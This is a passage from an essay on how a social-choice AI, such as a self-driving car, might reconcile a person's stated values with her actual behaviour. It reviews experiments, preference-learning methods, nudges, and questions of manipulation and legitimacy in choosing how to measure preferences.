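| Its opposite, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between a sensible rule and their own choices sided with the rule more than three times as often as with the choices. They more often dropped the opposite rules, so they weren't just obeying any rule they were shown. This is the best support here for following the environmentalist's statement, since it suggests that people often think their principle is right and their conduct is the mistake.

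The online results are much less encouraging. People treated independence and its opposite almost identically, so many may have been confused or inattentive. Those who scored above average on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%), while lower scorers were more likely to change their choices (36%) than to drop independence (17%). An idealised preference is supposed to be that of a careful thinker, yet the more careful thinkers didn't favour keeping the rule. This is only a correlation, though, and it concerns one rather technical rule.

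Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule in *Reconsidering mistakes*. For only two of the six rules did people change their choices significantly more often to fit the sensible version than to fit its opposite. One was the rule about A, B and C. The other was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is no longer available. Bayle and colleagues tested this second rule on 451 new people online. On average, participants changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 21% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 7%. The original effect reappeared but was smaller, and participants left most of the choices that broke the sensible rule unchanged.

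Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original experiment had pushed people towards the rules by including absurd opposites, which made the sensible rules look good, and by telling people that their choices were inconsistent with a rule. They removed the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". They also displayed the lotteries to show when someone might regret following a rule, and let participants reconsider all their choices about a rule together.

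Among the 237 people in the main analysis, about 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning the person kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it at the end. The other 30% were mistakes that people corrected. These figures include people who, unlike the environmentalist, had never endorsed the rule, so they don't show that most people in her position would side with their behaviour. Still, they make Baum's worry about the choice of method more concrete. Whether a person's reflection favours her principle may depend partly on how someone presents the conflict to her.

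If the environmentalist's car showed her the conflict, the laboratory results suggest that she would be more likely to slow down than to renounce her principle, and quite likely to do neither. This modestly supports the questionnaire, but the evidence is weaker in her case. Changing a lottery choice takes a few clicks, while slowing down would add six minutes to every trip. The studies were also short. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour, and Dickerson and colleagues timed a single shower. People also tire of resolving conflicts. In a version of the lottery experiment with more conflicts, participants left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. If the car raised the subject every morning, she might soon stop giving useful answers.

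She could resolve the conflict without thinking it through. According to dissonance theory, people can relieve their discomfort by changing their attitudes, and speeding drivers have many excuses. If she saw her log and decided that 75 is fine because everyone does it, she would be as consistent as if she had spent a month weighing the harm to strangers against her evenings at home.

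## Treating both as evidence about one person

An AI could treat the environmentalist's questionnaire and her driving record as imperfect measurements of one set of values. Similarly, a doctor whose two thermometers disagree can consider how each tends to go wrong and make her best estimate from both, instead of choosing one. The difficulty is explaining why the questionnaire and the driving record disagree.

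### One attitude at different costs

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1963 that words and deeds can express the same attitude but differ in difficulty. Ticking a box takes the environmentalist almost no effort, while driving at 60 adds six minutes to her trip. If she does the easy thing but not the hard one, she is no more inconsistent than a pupil who can add but can't do calculus.

Campbell's original version was strict: anyone who does a hard thing must also do every easier one. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, describe a looser version that uses the Rasch model, a formula common in educational testing:

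P = 1/(1 + exp(−(attitude − difficulty)))

The probability P that a person does something is 50% when her attitude equals the difficulty of the act, and it rises as her attitude gets stronger. Suppose endorsing slow driving has a difficulty of −2 and driving slowly has a difficulty of 3. A woman with an attitude of 1 will endorse slow driving with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 95%, and drive slowly with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12%. On this account, the environmentalist is consistent and moderately committed.

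| Strength of attitude | Endorses slow driving | Drives slowly | Endorses it but drives fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 2% | 72% |
| 1 | 95% | 12% | 84% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 12% |

The last column rests on the assumption that attitude is the only thing linking the two acts. It shows that the AI can learn little about her attitude from one tick and one speed log, because lukewarm and fairly keen environmentalists would both usually produce her pattern. To estimate her attitude more precisely, the AI would need to know more about what she does, such as whether she recycles, eats meat or gives money to environmental groups.

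Kaiser's own questionnaires include her problem. For *Assessing People's General Ecological Behavior* (2000), Kaiser and Wilson asked 686 Californian students about 51 kinds of behaviour, including whether they usually drove on freeways at under 60 miles per hour. Driving that slowly had a difficulty of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for belonging to an environmental organisation and −0.25 for recycling paper, so by this measure it was the hardest of the three.

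Driving that slowly was relatively easier in California than in Switzerland, probably because Swiss law allowed higher speeds. So a speed limit can change what people do without changing how much they care, and a car could do the same. If the environmentalist's car held 60 automatically and the difficulty of a slow trip fell from 3 to 0.5, her unchanged attitude of 1 would give her a 62% chance of leaving the setting alone.

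### How well one attitude fits

If the model is right, few people should do the hard thing while rejecting the easy one. Urban and Kaiser (2022), in *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries*, found this pattern in a survey of 27,998 people. Depending on the country, 37% to 65% were willing to pay a little more for green products but had not bought any with an environmental label in the past month. At most 2.4% had bought such products without being willing to pay more. The wording of the purchase question contributed to this pattern, though, because it counted only purchases made for environmental reasons, which someone unwilling to pay more would be unlikely to report.

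Urban and Kaiser also put 13 opinions and seven self-reported behaviours on a single scale. The answers contained on average 11% more random variation than the model predicted, which is a reasonable fit. People's scores correlated with their green shopping in every country, but only at 0.19 to 0.43. The shopping was self-reported too, so these correlations don't show how well the scores match what people actually bought.

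However, the answers of 244 of the 686 Californian students fitted the scale poorly. In *A General Measure of Ecological Behavior* (1998), Kaiser found the same for only nine of 445 Swiss adults. The Swiss answered yes or no, while the students used a five-point scale, which may explain some of the difference.

Researchers also disagree about whether attitudes matter as much for hard acts as for easy ones. Diekmann and Preisendörfer's German data suggested that environmental concern influences behaviour more when acting on it is easy. Under the Rasch model, however, a stronger attitude raises the odds of an easy act and a hard one by the same factor. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* describes a test by Kaiser and Schultz on 3,338 people that supports the model. Attitude correlated with behaviour at 0.54, and difficulty did not alter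 the relationship, except possibly for acts that almost everyone or almost nobody performs.

A more basic criticism is that there may be no lasting attitude to measure. *Attitude Research* argues that attitudes are researchers' inventions, and that the same findings make sense if people evaluate things afresh in each context. If so, a score of 1 would not describe the environmentalist either at her kitchen table or on the motorway.

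The model also can't show which explanation of her record is true. The environmentalist could get the same score whether she was insincere, weak-willed or more concerned about her time than about the climate, because calling slow driving "difficult" doesn't explain why she avoids it.

### Pooling choices and answers

Transport economists have practical reasons to combine stated and revealed preferences. A railway can't observe passengers choosing better trains that it hasn't introduced yet. On existing routes, the faster option often costs more, so it is hard to tell whether a passenger cares about time or money. A questionnaire can vary journey time and price separately. The environmentalist's fuel bill and emissions always rise together, but a questionnaire could separate them by asking whether she would choose a cleaner fuel at the same price.

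In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada studied travellers on a Japanese route served by trains, buses and cars. They recorded how people had travelled, and asked bus and car passengers how they would travel if the trains improved. Their method assumes that a person gives the same relative weight to time and money in her actual trips and in her answers, but that one source may be noisier. In the logistic rule for the environmentalist's trips, this would mean using the same value of time and the same carbon value for her driving and her answers, with a separate b, or reliability, for each. The software then searches for the values that make the two records together as likely as possible.

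For business trips, people's behaviour implied that an hour was worth about 1,500 yen, and their answers implied about 400. The joint estimate was 560. None of these figures is precise, because no estimated effect of travel time was statistically significant at the 5% level. The joint estimate may be closer to the answers partly because there were 434 answers and only 255 actual choices. An AI that sent the environmentalist a longer questionnaire could similarly shift its estimate of her values towards her answers.

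Economists can use the Swait-Louviere test to check whether the two sources share the same weights. They compare how well a model fits the data with shared weights and with separate ones. According to SurveyEngine's software guide, *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a significant difference means that the two data sets can't be combined.

Morikawa and colleagues don't report this test, but their published figures allow a rough version. Forcing the weights to be equal gives a test statistic of about 14, well above the 7.8 needed for significance, so their data appear to fail. The failure is less certain than it looks because their standard calculation treats all the observations as independent. *Combining RP and SP data* criticises this assumption, since the same person usually answers several hypothetical questions. The answers also came only from bus and car passengers, so the two sources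 partly describe different people.

When the two sources give different weights, an analyst can discard one source, or use shared weights where the sources match and separate weights elsewhere. Morikawa and colleagues did something similar with the general preference for trains that time and cost did not explain. It differed between the two sources, so they estimated it separately for each and used the estimate from behaviour in their forecasts, because "our concern is actual behavior, not experimental response".

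That is a sensible rule for a railway, which sells tickets to people who actually travel. For the environmentalist, an analyst could use the same weights on time and money for both sources and estimate her concern about carbon twice, once from her questionnaire and once from her behaviour, but someone would still have to choose which carbon figure the car uses. The railway's reasoning might even favour the questionnaire, because a social choice AI is trying to find out what she thinks is right.

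### Learning from several kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this approach to almost anything a person does around a robot. It treats each act as a noisy choice from a set of options, some of them unstated. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she thought stopping was better than what it was about to do. If nobody has walked on a clean carpet, the robot can infer that people want to keep it clean. Each kind of evidence has its own reliability, and the robot multiplies the probabilities to find the goals that best explain all the evidence.

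This works well when the sources are noisy but badly when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the environmentalist drives fast on 17 trips out of 20, but in a questionnaire about the same trips chooses to drive slowly 17 times. If a single set of values lies behind both records, driving fast is either better or worse for her. Random mistakes can make her choose the better option less reliably, but they are very unlikely to make her choose the worse one 17 times out of 20. The best explanation therefore treats one source as informative and the other as random, and it fits equally well whichever source it treats as random.

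Adding a term for bias removes the deadlock. The software could assume that a bias pulls her towards speed whenever she drives, as Kaiser's difficulty does, or towards virtue whenever she fills in a form. Both assumptions would fit the 40 choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals and biases still applies when a questionnaire is added, because answering one is also behaviour.

More varied evidence can help a little. Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also informative. If the environmentalist overrides the slow setting every morning but never changes her questionnaire answer, although she easily could, she may want to keep the standard even while she breaks it, or she may have forgotten that the questionnaire exists.

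An AI can also consider what she had in mind when she answered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written goal as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer was probably imagining. An AI using this method plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Her "60" is good evidence of what she wants on an ordinary commute, but poor evidence of what she wants on a drive to hospital.

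### When the sources conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a conflict much like the environmentalist's. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. A program that infers her goal only from her words will assign a high probability to toast, while one that uses only her behaviour will favour cake just as strongly. At least one of them must be wrong, and multiplying their probabilities could produce nonsense, because no goal makes both her words and her behaviour likely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the AI should become less certain instead.

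The method starts with a proportion, such as 30%. It simulates behaviour in which 30% of the examples follow one source's goals and 70% follow the other's, then infers one set of goals that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions produces a range of possible goals. Following any of these goals provably leaves the person no worse off, on average, than following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is modest, since an AI that picked a source at random would satisfy it too.

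A variant also allows each source to be right about different things. For example, the environmentalist's driving might better show what her time is worth to her, while her questionnaire might better show how much she cares about carbon.

The methods were tested in a simulated kitchen, where a robot could turn flour into dough and dough into either toast or cake, but could not undo any step. When the sources disagreed about toast and cake, the best choice was to make dough and wait, which kept both options open. The main method and the variant were the least likely to let one source overwhelm the other just because its numbers were bigger, but with them the robot sometimes did nothing. The test was very small, and the robot could not ask Alice anything.

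### Caution on a motorway

A car on the motorway has no equivalent of making dough and waiting. It has to travel at some speed, and lost minutes and burnt fuel can't be recovered, so "acting cautiously" could mean several things.

Suppose the AI thinks the environmentalist's time is worth $20 an hour. It also thinks she is equally likely to value a tonne of emissions at $200, which would fit her driving, or at $1,000, which would fit her answer. The table shows how much worse off she would be, by her own values, than if she drove at the better of 60 and 75. It assumes that the time saved and the extra fuel burnt rise in proportion between those speeds.

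| Speed | Loss if a tonne is worth $200 to her | Loss if a tonne is worth $1,000 to her | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | $0.87 | $0 | $0.44 |
| About 68 mph | $0.37 | $0.37 | $0.37 |
| 75 mph | $0 | $0.65 | $0.33 |

A car that minimised her average loss would drive at 75, while one that limited the worst possible mistake would drive at about 68. If caution meant avoiding harm to other people, the car would drive at 60. The result also depends heavily on the figure of $1,000 a tonne. Her questionnaire doesn't supply that figure, since her answer of 60 implies only a value of at least $660. At $1,500 a tonne, the average loss would be lowest at 60.

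Jeon and colleagues warn that an AI with a mistaken model of human behaviour can end up with worse goals than a designer would have written by hand. They suggest that designers of autonomous cars may need to fix some limits in advance. An obvious one would be a range of permitted speeds, which would also reduce the damage from a bad guess about carbon.

### Asking her

The car could ask her before setting off. Given the odds in the table, it would drive at 75 without asking, so a reliable answer would save her about 33 cents a trip on average. A question that takes 20 seconds uses about 11 cents' worth of her time, and one answer could apply to hundreds of trips.

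The car's choice of question matters. Asking her how fast she should drive would be useless, because the AI can already predict that she will say 60. Jeon and colleagues have the robot choose the kind of feedback that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In their experiments, it was best to ask for demonstrations at first, when the robot had little information, and for comparisons between two options later.

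The car could therefore offer her the cleaner fuel at $500 a tonne. She should refuse if a tonne is worth $200 to her and accept if it is worth $1,000. She should have to pay real money to avoid hypothetical bias.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' example of booking a flight shows when asking is most useful. Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Her four options range from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. Either of the middle two could suit her best if her real priorities lie between her words and her habits, so the assistant should ask her before it books. Alice can settle the matter by looking at the four flights, but the environmentalist has known the facts about her commute for years, so asking her again helps only if she would give the car a new answer.

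### Two standards in one person

All these methods treat the disagreement as a measurement problem. If the environmentalist has one set of values, and her statements and behaviour are both imperfect evidence of it, combining them should give a better estimate. But she may hold two standards, one for what is right and another for what she is prepared to live with. More data would then clarify both standards without reconciling them, and deciding how much each should count would be an ethical choice.

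The weights are easy to overlook because they look technical. Programmers often combine two sets of goals by multiplying one by a number they choose and then adding the two. In joint estimation, the number of questions and an assumption about which source is biased can both affect the result. A designer could decide the environmentalist's speed through any of these settings without discussing ethics.

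Defenders of combining can reply that the AI should find out how much conflict remains before anyone chooses the weights. Some of it may disappear once the AI allows for misremembered speeds, careless answers and the effort of driving slowly. Statistical tests can suggest whether one standard is enough. Kaiser and Wilson reanalysed 2,257 Americans' opinions of Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, the candidates in the 1984 presidential election. A model with two separate attitudes fitted the opinions significantly better than one with a single preference between the men, but it explained only slightly more of the variation in reported votes (74.5%, compared with 72%).

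The difference hardly matters for predicting votes. It matters more to someone acting on a person's behalf, because a voter who likes both candidates and one who dislikes both could have the same single score but want quite different things from politics.

If two standards remain, the AI could treat them as if they came from two voters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that combining conflicting goals resembles combining the preferences of different people, which a social choice AI has to do anyway. Giving each standard an equal say is easier to defend than ignoring one, and it doesn't require the designer to decide whether speed or clean air is better.

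If the AI treats the environmentalist's stated ethics and her behaviour as two voters, it can also look for trades between them. Suppose she makes ten trips a week. She is late for three of them, when her time is worth $40 an hour, and on the other seven it is worth $10. Compared with always driving at 75, driving at 68 on every trip would save about 8 kilograms of carbon dioxide a week and cost her about $8 in time. Driving at 75 when she is late and at 60 otherwise would save about 13 kilograms and cost her about $7. The second arrangement is better by both standards, so the AI can recommend it over the first without weighing one against the other.

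Deals like this narrow the ethical choice but don't remove it. Driving slowly on five of the easy mornings, or on all seven and two of the late ones, would also leave no way to satisfy one voter better without disappointing the other. Harsanyi showed that maximising a weighted sum of people's preferences leads to arrangements of this kind, but his theorem doesn't supply the weights. Giving each voter an equal vote still requires someone to decide how many voters there are. If the environmentalist wants to drive slowly because of the climate, her neighbours' lungs and the noise, those reasons could count as one voter or three, and with three votes to one her car would never exceed 60.

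## Letting the designer or the person choose the measurement

Combining the two sources still leaves questions that data cannot settle, such as which source to treat as biased or how many votes the environmentalist's reasons should get. Baum argues that the designer has to decide these questions, and that the decisions are ethical even when they look technical.

### Baum's argument

Baum argues that practicality and accuracy don't settle whether to use the environmentalist's questionnaire or her driving record, so whoever chooses the measurement is also choosing how her car will drive. Social choice was supposed to keep designers from making that kind of choice.

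A designer can choose the measurement without choosing the result. Suppose a carmaker decides to follow the questionnaire for every customer before anyone has filled one in. That decision slows the environmentalist down, but it speeds up a timid driver who answers 70 and usually drives at 62. Every electoral system likewise helps some parties and hurts others, yet few people conclude that holding an election is no better than letting the author of the electoral law appoint the government.

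Baum could reply that the carmaker can guess the result in advance, because people's stated standards are usually stricter than their conduct. A company that follows questionnaires therefore knows that its cars will probably go slower overall. This reply shows that the choice of measurement can't be neutral, but the customers still limit what the company can do. Its choice affects only drivers whose words and conduct conflict, since both measurements otherwise give the same speed. For the environmentalist, who is one of these drivers, the company can justify 60 or 75 but not 50 or 90.

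The argument refutes the claim that social choice is neutral, but not the claim that it gives people a real say. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a related argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum is not Seth Baum, whose example this is). They argue that combining many people's views cannot avoid deep moral commitments and only moves them, often to where they are hard to see. A carmaker can at least make them easier to see by telling its customers which measurement it uses and why.

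### Picking the measurement with the better result

A designer who accepts all this might pick the measurement that leads to better driving. Baum compares this to a nudge, the economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for arranging a decision so that people tend to choose well but remain free to choose otherwise. His example is a state that registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. A carmaker could likewise offer both measurements in a menu and preselect one.

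Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism. Paternalism normally means acting for someone's own good, so the word is an odd fit for Baum's example of organ donation, which is for the good of other people. Similarly, Baum says that going faster in her car may be better for the environmentalist, while saving energy may be better for society. The designer has to decide whose good he means before he can pick the better result.

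People tend to keep a preselected option partly because they use it as a reference point, and they usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If the environmentalist's car starts out at 75, switching to the 60 from her questionnaire feels like losing six minutes. If it starts out at 60, switching to the 75 from her driving record feels like paying 75 cents and dirtying the air. Defaults also save people the effort of comparing the alternatives, according to *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a paper on green shopping.

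Researchers disagree about how strongly nudges affect people. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, the largest meta-analysis, by Mertens and colleagues, used more than 200 studies and over 440 effect sizes and concluded that nudging works in many settings. But journals are more likely to publish successful experiments, which inflates the average published effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also interpreted the data much less favourably than Mertens and colleagues did.

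DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two organisations that test nudges for governments. Because these records did not depend on journal publication, they provide a useful check on published results. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these nudges raised the share of people who did what they encouraged by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. The small effect was statistically solid, so "no evidence" is probably too pessimistic a summary of nudging in general.

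These averages combine defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, and defaults may well be stronger than most. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations for defaults, but this is based on only 14 observations and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

The difference between these estimates matters a great deal to a carmaker. Take a million drivers who, like the environmentalist, say 60 and drive at 75, and make her 30-mile trip 480 times a year. Suppose half of them would choose for their cars to follow the questionnaire if the menu had no default. The table shows roughly what preselecting the questionnaire would add, assuming nobody takes over from the car.

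| Assumed strength of the default | Drivers whose cars follow the questionnaire | Extra carbon dioxide prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percentage points, as in the government trials | 51% | 13,000 tonnes |
| 0.17 standard deviations | 57% | 62,000 tonnes |
| 0.58 standard deviations | 72% | 200,000 tonnes |
| 1.00 standard deviation | 84% | 310,000 tonnes |

A default for speed may also wear off faster than one for organ donation. Most people think about organ donation once, if ever, but a driver with a slow car notices it every morning.

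### Choice engines that count harm to others

Sunstein's more recent *Brave New World?* (2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of nudge, a "choice engine" that asks people about themselves and their preferences and then recommends what to choose. One example is a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more today and saves $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers turn down such bargains because they give too much weight to the present, and an AI need not share that bias. The engine might rank the options as good, better and best. A more paternalistic one might ask "are you sure?" or require extra clicks, and the most paternalistic would forbid some options.

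Personal recommendations are meant to solve a problem with ordinary nudges, which can affect the wrong people. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels change the choices of people with good self-control more than those of people without it. A slow default could fail in the same way if a conscientious driver with a good reason to hurry kept it while the weak-willed driver it was meant for overrode it.

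Sunstein would also let choice engines take account of externalities, and says they might nudge or even require people to do the same. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he still insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things.

Counting the harm to others doesn't guarantee that the environmentalist's car slows down. If her engine priced a tonne of carbon dioxide at $200 and her time at $20 an hour, it would still recommend 75. At that carbon price, it would recommend 60 only to people whose time it valued at less than about $11.30 an hour. If it estimated the value of people's time from their wages, it would recommend 60 mostly to poor people, who would get home later, and a designer would have to decide whether that was fair.

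The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a response to *Liberal AI*, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. This might be worrying because a driver whose car always chose sensibly would have little reason to keep thinking about how she ought to drive. After a few years, her ethical view might be whatever the car recommended. Sunstein can answer that she remains free to overrule it, but that freedom matters less if she has stopped using it.

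He worries more about the engines' developers, who may be badly informed or self-interested and could exploit the biases they claim to correct. He therefore wants laws against deception and manipulation. Even so, he told an audience that choice engines were an "entirely realistic" way to mitigate climate change, according to The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*.

### Letting her choose

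The designer could instead show the environmentalist both measurements and let her pick. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar approach at 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to places such as shelters and food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend who should get each donation. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients each built a model of their views, and the algorithm counted the models' choices as votes.

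Each participant could build a model in two ways. In the first, she answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time and the local poverty rate. Software learned from her answers how much each fact mattered to her. In the second, she wrote the rules herself by giving points to each fact. Most participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the learned model.

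Fifteen people went on to compare their learned model with their handwritten rules. The researchers hid which was which, and went through every case in which the two disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new questions. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Across the 14 people for whom Lee and colleagues give accuracy figures, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers on average and the handwritten rules matched 78%.

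Nearly everyone chose the model that seemed closer to their beliefs. Some who preferred the learned model thought it balanced the facts more subtly. Four of the five who preferred their own rules said the software had picked up things they disagreed with or given weight to facts they considered unimportant. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his rules because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions, even though the rules matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He would presumably want the environmentalist's car to follow the questionnaire.

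One of the charity's own staff made the opposite choice. She favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules, but when she answered questions about particular donations, she thought about her daily work and gave more weight to travel time. Her rules appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond that routine, but she chose the learned model, which reflected her answers, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She is the closest case in the study to the environmentalist.

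A ten-to-five split among participants is too little evidence to show what most people would choose. For many participants, the learned model was the one they had finished last, so they may have chosen it because it was more up to date. It was also trained on answers to hypothetical questions rather than on participants' behaviour. Nobody had to drive further because they chose fairness, whereas the environmentalist would be choosing between a principle and her own convenience.

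Giving people a choice doesn't remove the designer's influence either. Participants said that comparing organisations felt emotional, while one called writing rules "robotic", so the researchers affected people's views by deciding how to ask for them. A carmaker would likewise decide which options appear in the car's menu. Baum points out that some people will never open that menu, and their cars will follow the company's default measurement.

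People may also choose badly, as Ellis and Huang's participants did when they picked the better agent little more often than chance. That would be a serious objection if the aim were to predict what the environmentalist will do, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out which of her two standards she wants to live under, because no prediction can replace her authority on that question. Her answer could still go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current training methods for fitting AI to a fixed snapshot of preferences while people and the world keep changing, and relying on a box she ticked when she bought the car would have the same problem.

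The people who breathe her exhaust have a stronger complaint. Letting her choose the measurement settles the conflict between what she says and what she does, but it gives these people no say in the result.

### Taking the standard from outside her

A designer who takes that complaint seriously might stop looking to the environmentalist for the answer. Baum thinks designers should consider giving the AI a fixed ethical view. A car built to maximise everyone's welfare, for example, would weigh her six minutes against the harm from 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, without letting either her questionnaire or her driving record decide the matter.

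One objection is that letting the designer choose the measurement imposes the designer's ethics on everyone else. Baum replies that designers impose some of their ethics anyway, and that social choice and utilitarian designs can lead to the same driving. A social choice car that counted the views of future generations might drive to save fuel, and so might a utilitarian car that counted their welfare.

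This reply is only partly convincing. A social choice car and a car with a fixed ethics may drive at the same speed today, but only the first can adjust if the environmentalist changes her mind. A fixed ethics doesn't fully avoid the measurement problem either. To maximise welfare, the car needs an estimate of what six minutes are worth to her, which would have to come from her choices or her answers.

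Baum has also suggested a hybrid, which would mainly maximise welfare but defer to people's own values wherever that did little harm. A car designed this way might well let the environmentalist decide if it counted only the harm from a single trip, which is small. Its designer would then again have to choose between her questionnaire and her driving record. If the car counted the harm over a million drivers, which is large, it might decide for her.

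Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are only information about what people value, and that an AI should take its standard from the norms of its social role. Something similar already happens in chatbot training. The people who rate replies mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they would like for themselves.

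Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal for general-purpose assistants. A good assistant, in their account, doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants. It helps with hard choices without claiming to know the best answer, respects the person's values as well as her immediate requests, and takes other people into account. Similarly, a good chauffeur asks his passenger whether she is in a hurry instead of studying how she drives at weekends. If she isn't in a hurry, he drives smoothly and at a moderate speed.

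That attractive picture doesn't determine a speed. Respecting the environmentalist's values suggests driving at 60, but modesty about hard choices suggests letting her choose the speed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. This seems to bring the problem back, because a driver could argue for economical cars in the negotiation and then drive home at 75.

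Here, though, there is a good reason to go by what people say, because people who negotiate a rule agree to be bound by it. A legislator's vote for a speed limit counts even if she speeds. Negotiation can also include people outside the car. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto over an AI that copies their work, even when most users would enjoy it, and people who live beside a motorway could claim something similar.

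*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that if the people negotiating have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that many social norms are oppressive. The position paper's remedy is a floor of requirements that nobody can negotiate away, even though this rules out many of people's actual preferences. For cars, the floor might be a maximum speed and a minimum following distance. This would protect people from the worst agreements, but whoever set the floor would need a fixed ethical view to do it.

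### Measurement as a form of power

People have reason to compete for the power to choose the measurement. Baum (2024) defines manipulation as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting decision suits whoever took the action. By that definition, a designer who picks a measurement because he likes its results is manipulating the process, even if he means well.

In the most respectable version, a designer lists the measurements that have a decent ethical case, works out what each would lead to, and adopts the one that suits him. A carmaker that wants to advertise short journeys could say it respects what customers really choose, while one that has to meet an emissions target could say it respects their considered values. Either statement would be defensible and wouldn't reveal the company's motive, so this version is hard to detect.

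Baum also describes cruder methods, such as loaded questions and restricted options. The environmentalist might answer no to both "Should your car pollute the air to save you six minutes?" and "Should your car make you late to save 75 cents?" A menu that offered only 70, 75 and 80 would keep her from giving her real answer. Baum illustrates his summary of the paper with a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, on which the circle for "yes" was larger than the one for "no".

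Relying on behaviour is no safer, because advertising can influence what people do as well as how they vote. A carmaker also has more direct methods. It could make the cabin so quiet that 75 feels like 60, record that the environmentalist now drives faster, and conclude that she likes speed. Outsiders could also interfere by hacking the software or feeding it misleading data.

Baum compares this to authoritarian governments holding sham elections to look legitimate. A carmaker is much less powerful than a dictator, since its customers can buy a different car. But they can only do that if they know what the company is doing, and a company that says "the car learned it from you" gives them little reason to check.

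Under Baum's broad definition, some manipulation is good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed whose values counted. He suggests three tests for telling good manipulation from bad: whether an existing social choice process, such as democratic law, supports it; whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation; and whether an ethical theory other than social choice approves of it. Showing the environmentalist accurate fuel figures before she answers would probably pass the second test, and a loaded question would fail it. A photograph of a child with an inhaler is harder to judge, because it might remind her of a real harm or merely upset her. Baum argues that society's aggregate values can't provide the standard for deciding, because manipulation changes those values.

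Some precautions would help without settling that question. A carmaker could commit itself to a measurement and to the wording of its questions before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. It could also run both measurements on the same drivers and publish the two average speeds. If the average was 63 miles per hour from the questionnaires and 72 from the driving records, everyone could see that the company's choice of measurement changed the result by nine miles per hour, and could ask who had gained from it.

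## Whether the two measurements ask the same question

The environmentalist's questionnaire and her driving record may measure different things, although the methods described so far treat them as competing answers to the same question. Her driving record shows how fast she chooses to drive each morning on a road where most people are doing 75, while her questionnaire may show how fast she thinks everyone ought to drive. A person can want everyone on the motorway to drive more slowly and still see no point in slowing down alone. If that is her view, she hasn't contradicted herself, and the AI has to work out which measurement is relevant to the decision it is making.

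### Consumers and citizens

In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that not all political questions are economic. He later used himself as an illustration in a passage from his 1988 book *The Economy of the Earth*, which Partridge (2002) quoted in *Consumer or Citizen?* Sagoff admits that he speeds on the highway yet wants the police to enforce the speeding laws. He also says that he bribed a judge to fix his traffic tickets and then helped vote the judge out, and that his car has an ecology sticker but drips oil wherever he parks it.

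Sagoff explains the conflict by saying that people have two roles. As a consumer, a person pursues what she wants for herself, and as a citizen, she judges what is right for the community. He asked his students whether they would visit a ski resort that Disney had proposed for Sequoia National Park, and many said they would love to. Nearly all the students also thought that Disney shouldn't be allowed to build it. Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to treat that judgment as one more preference and put a price on it. He compares this to deciding whether a defendant is guilty by asking the jurors, before they hear any evidence, which verdict they would prefer.

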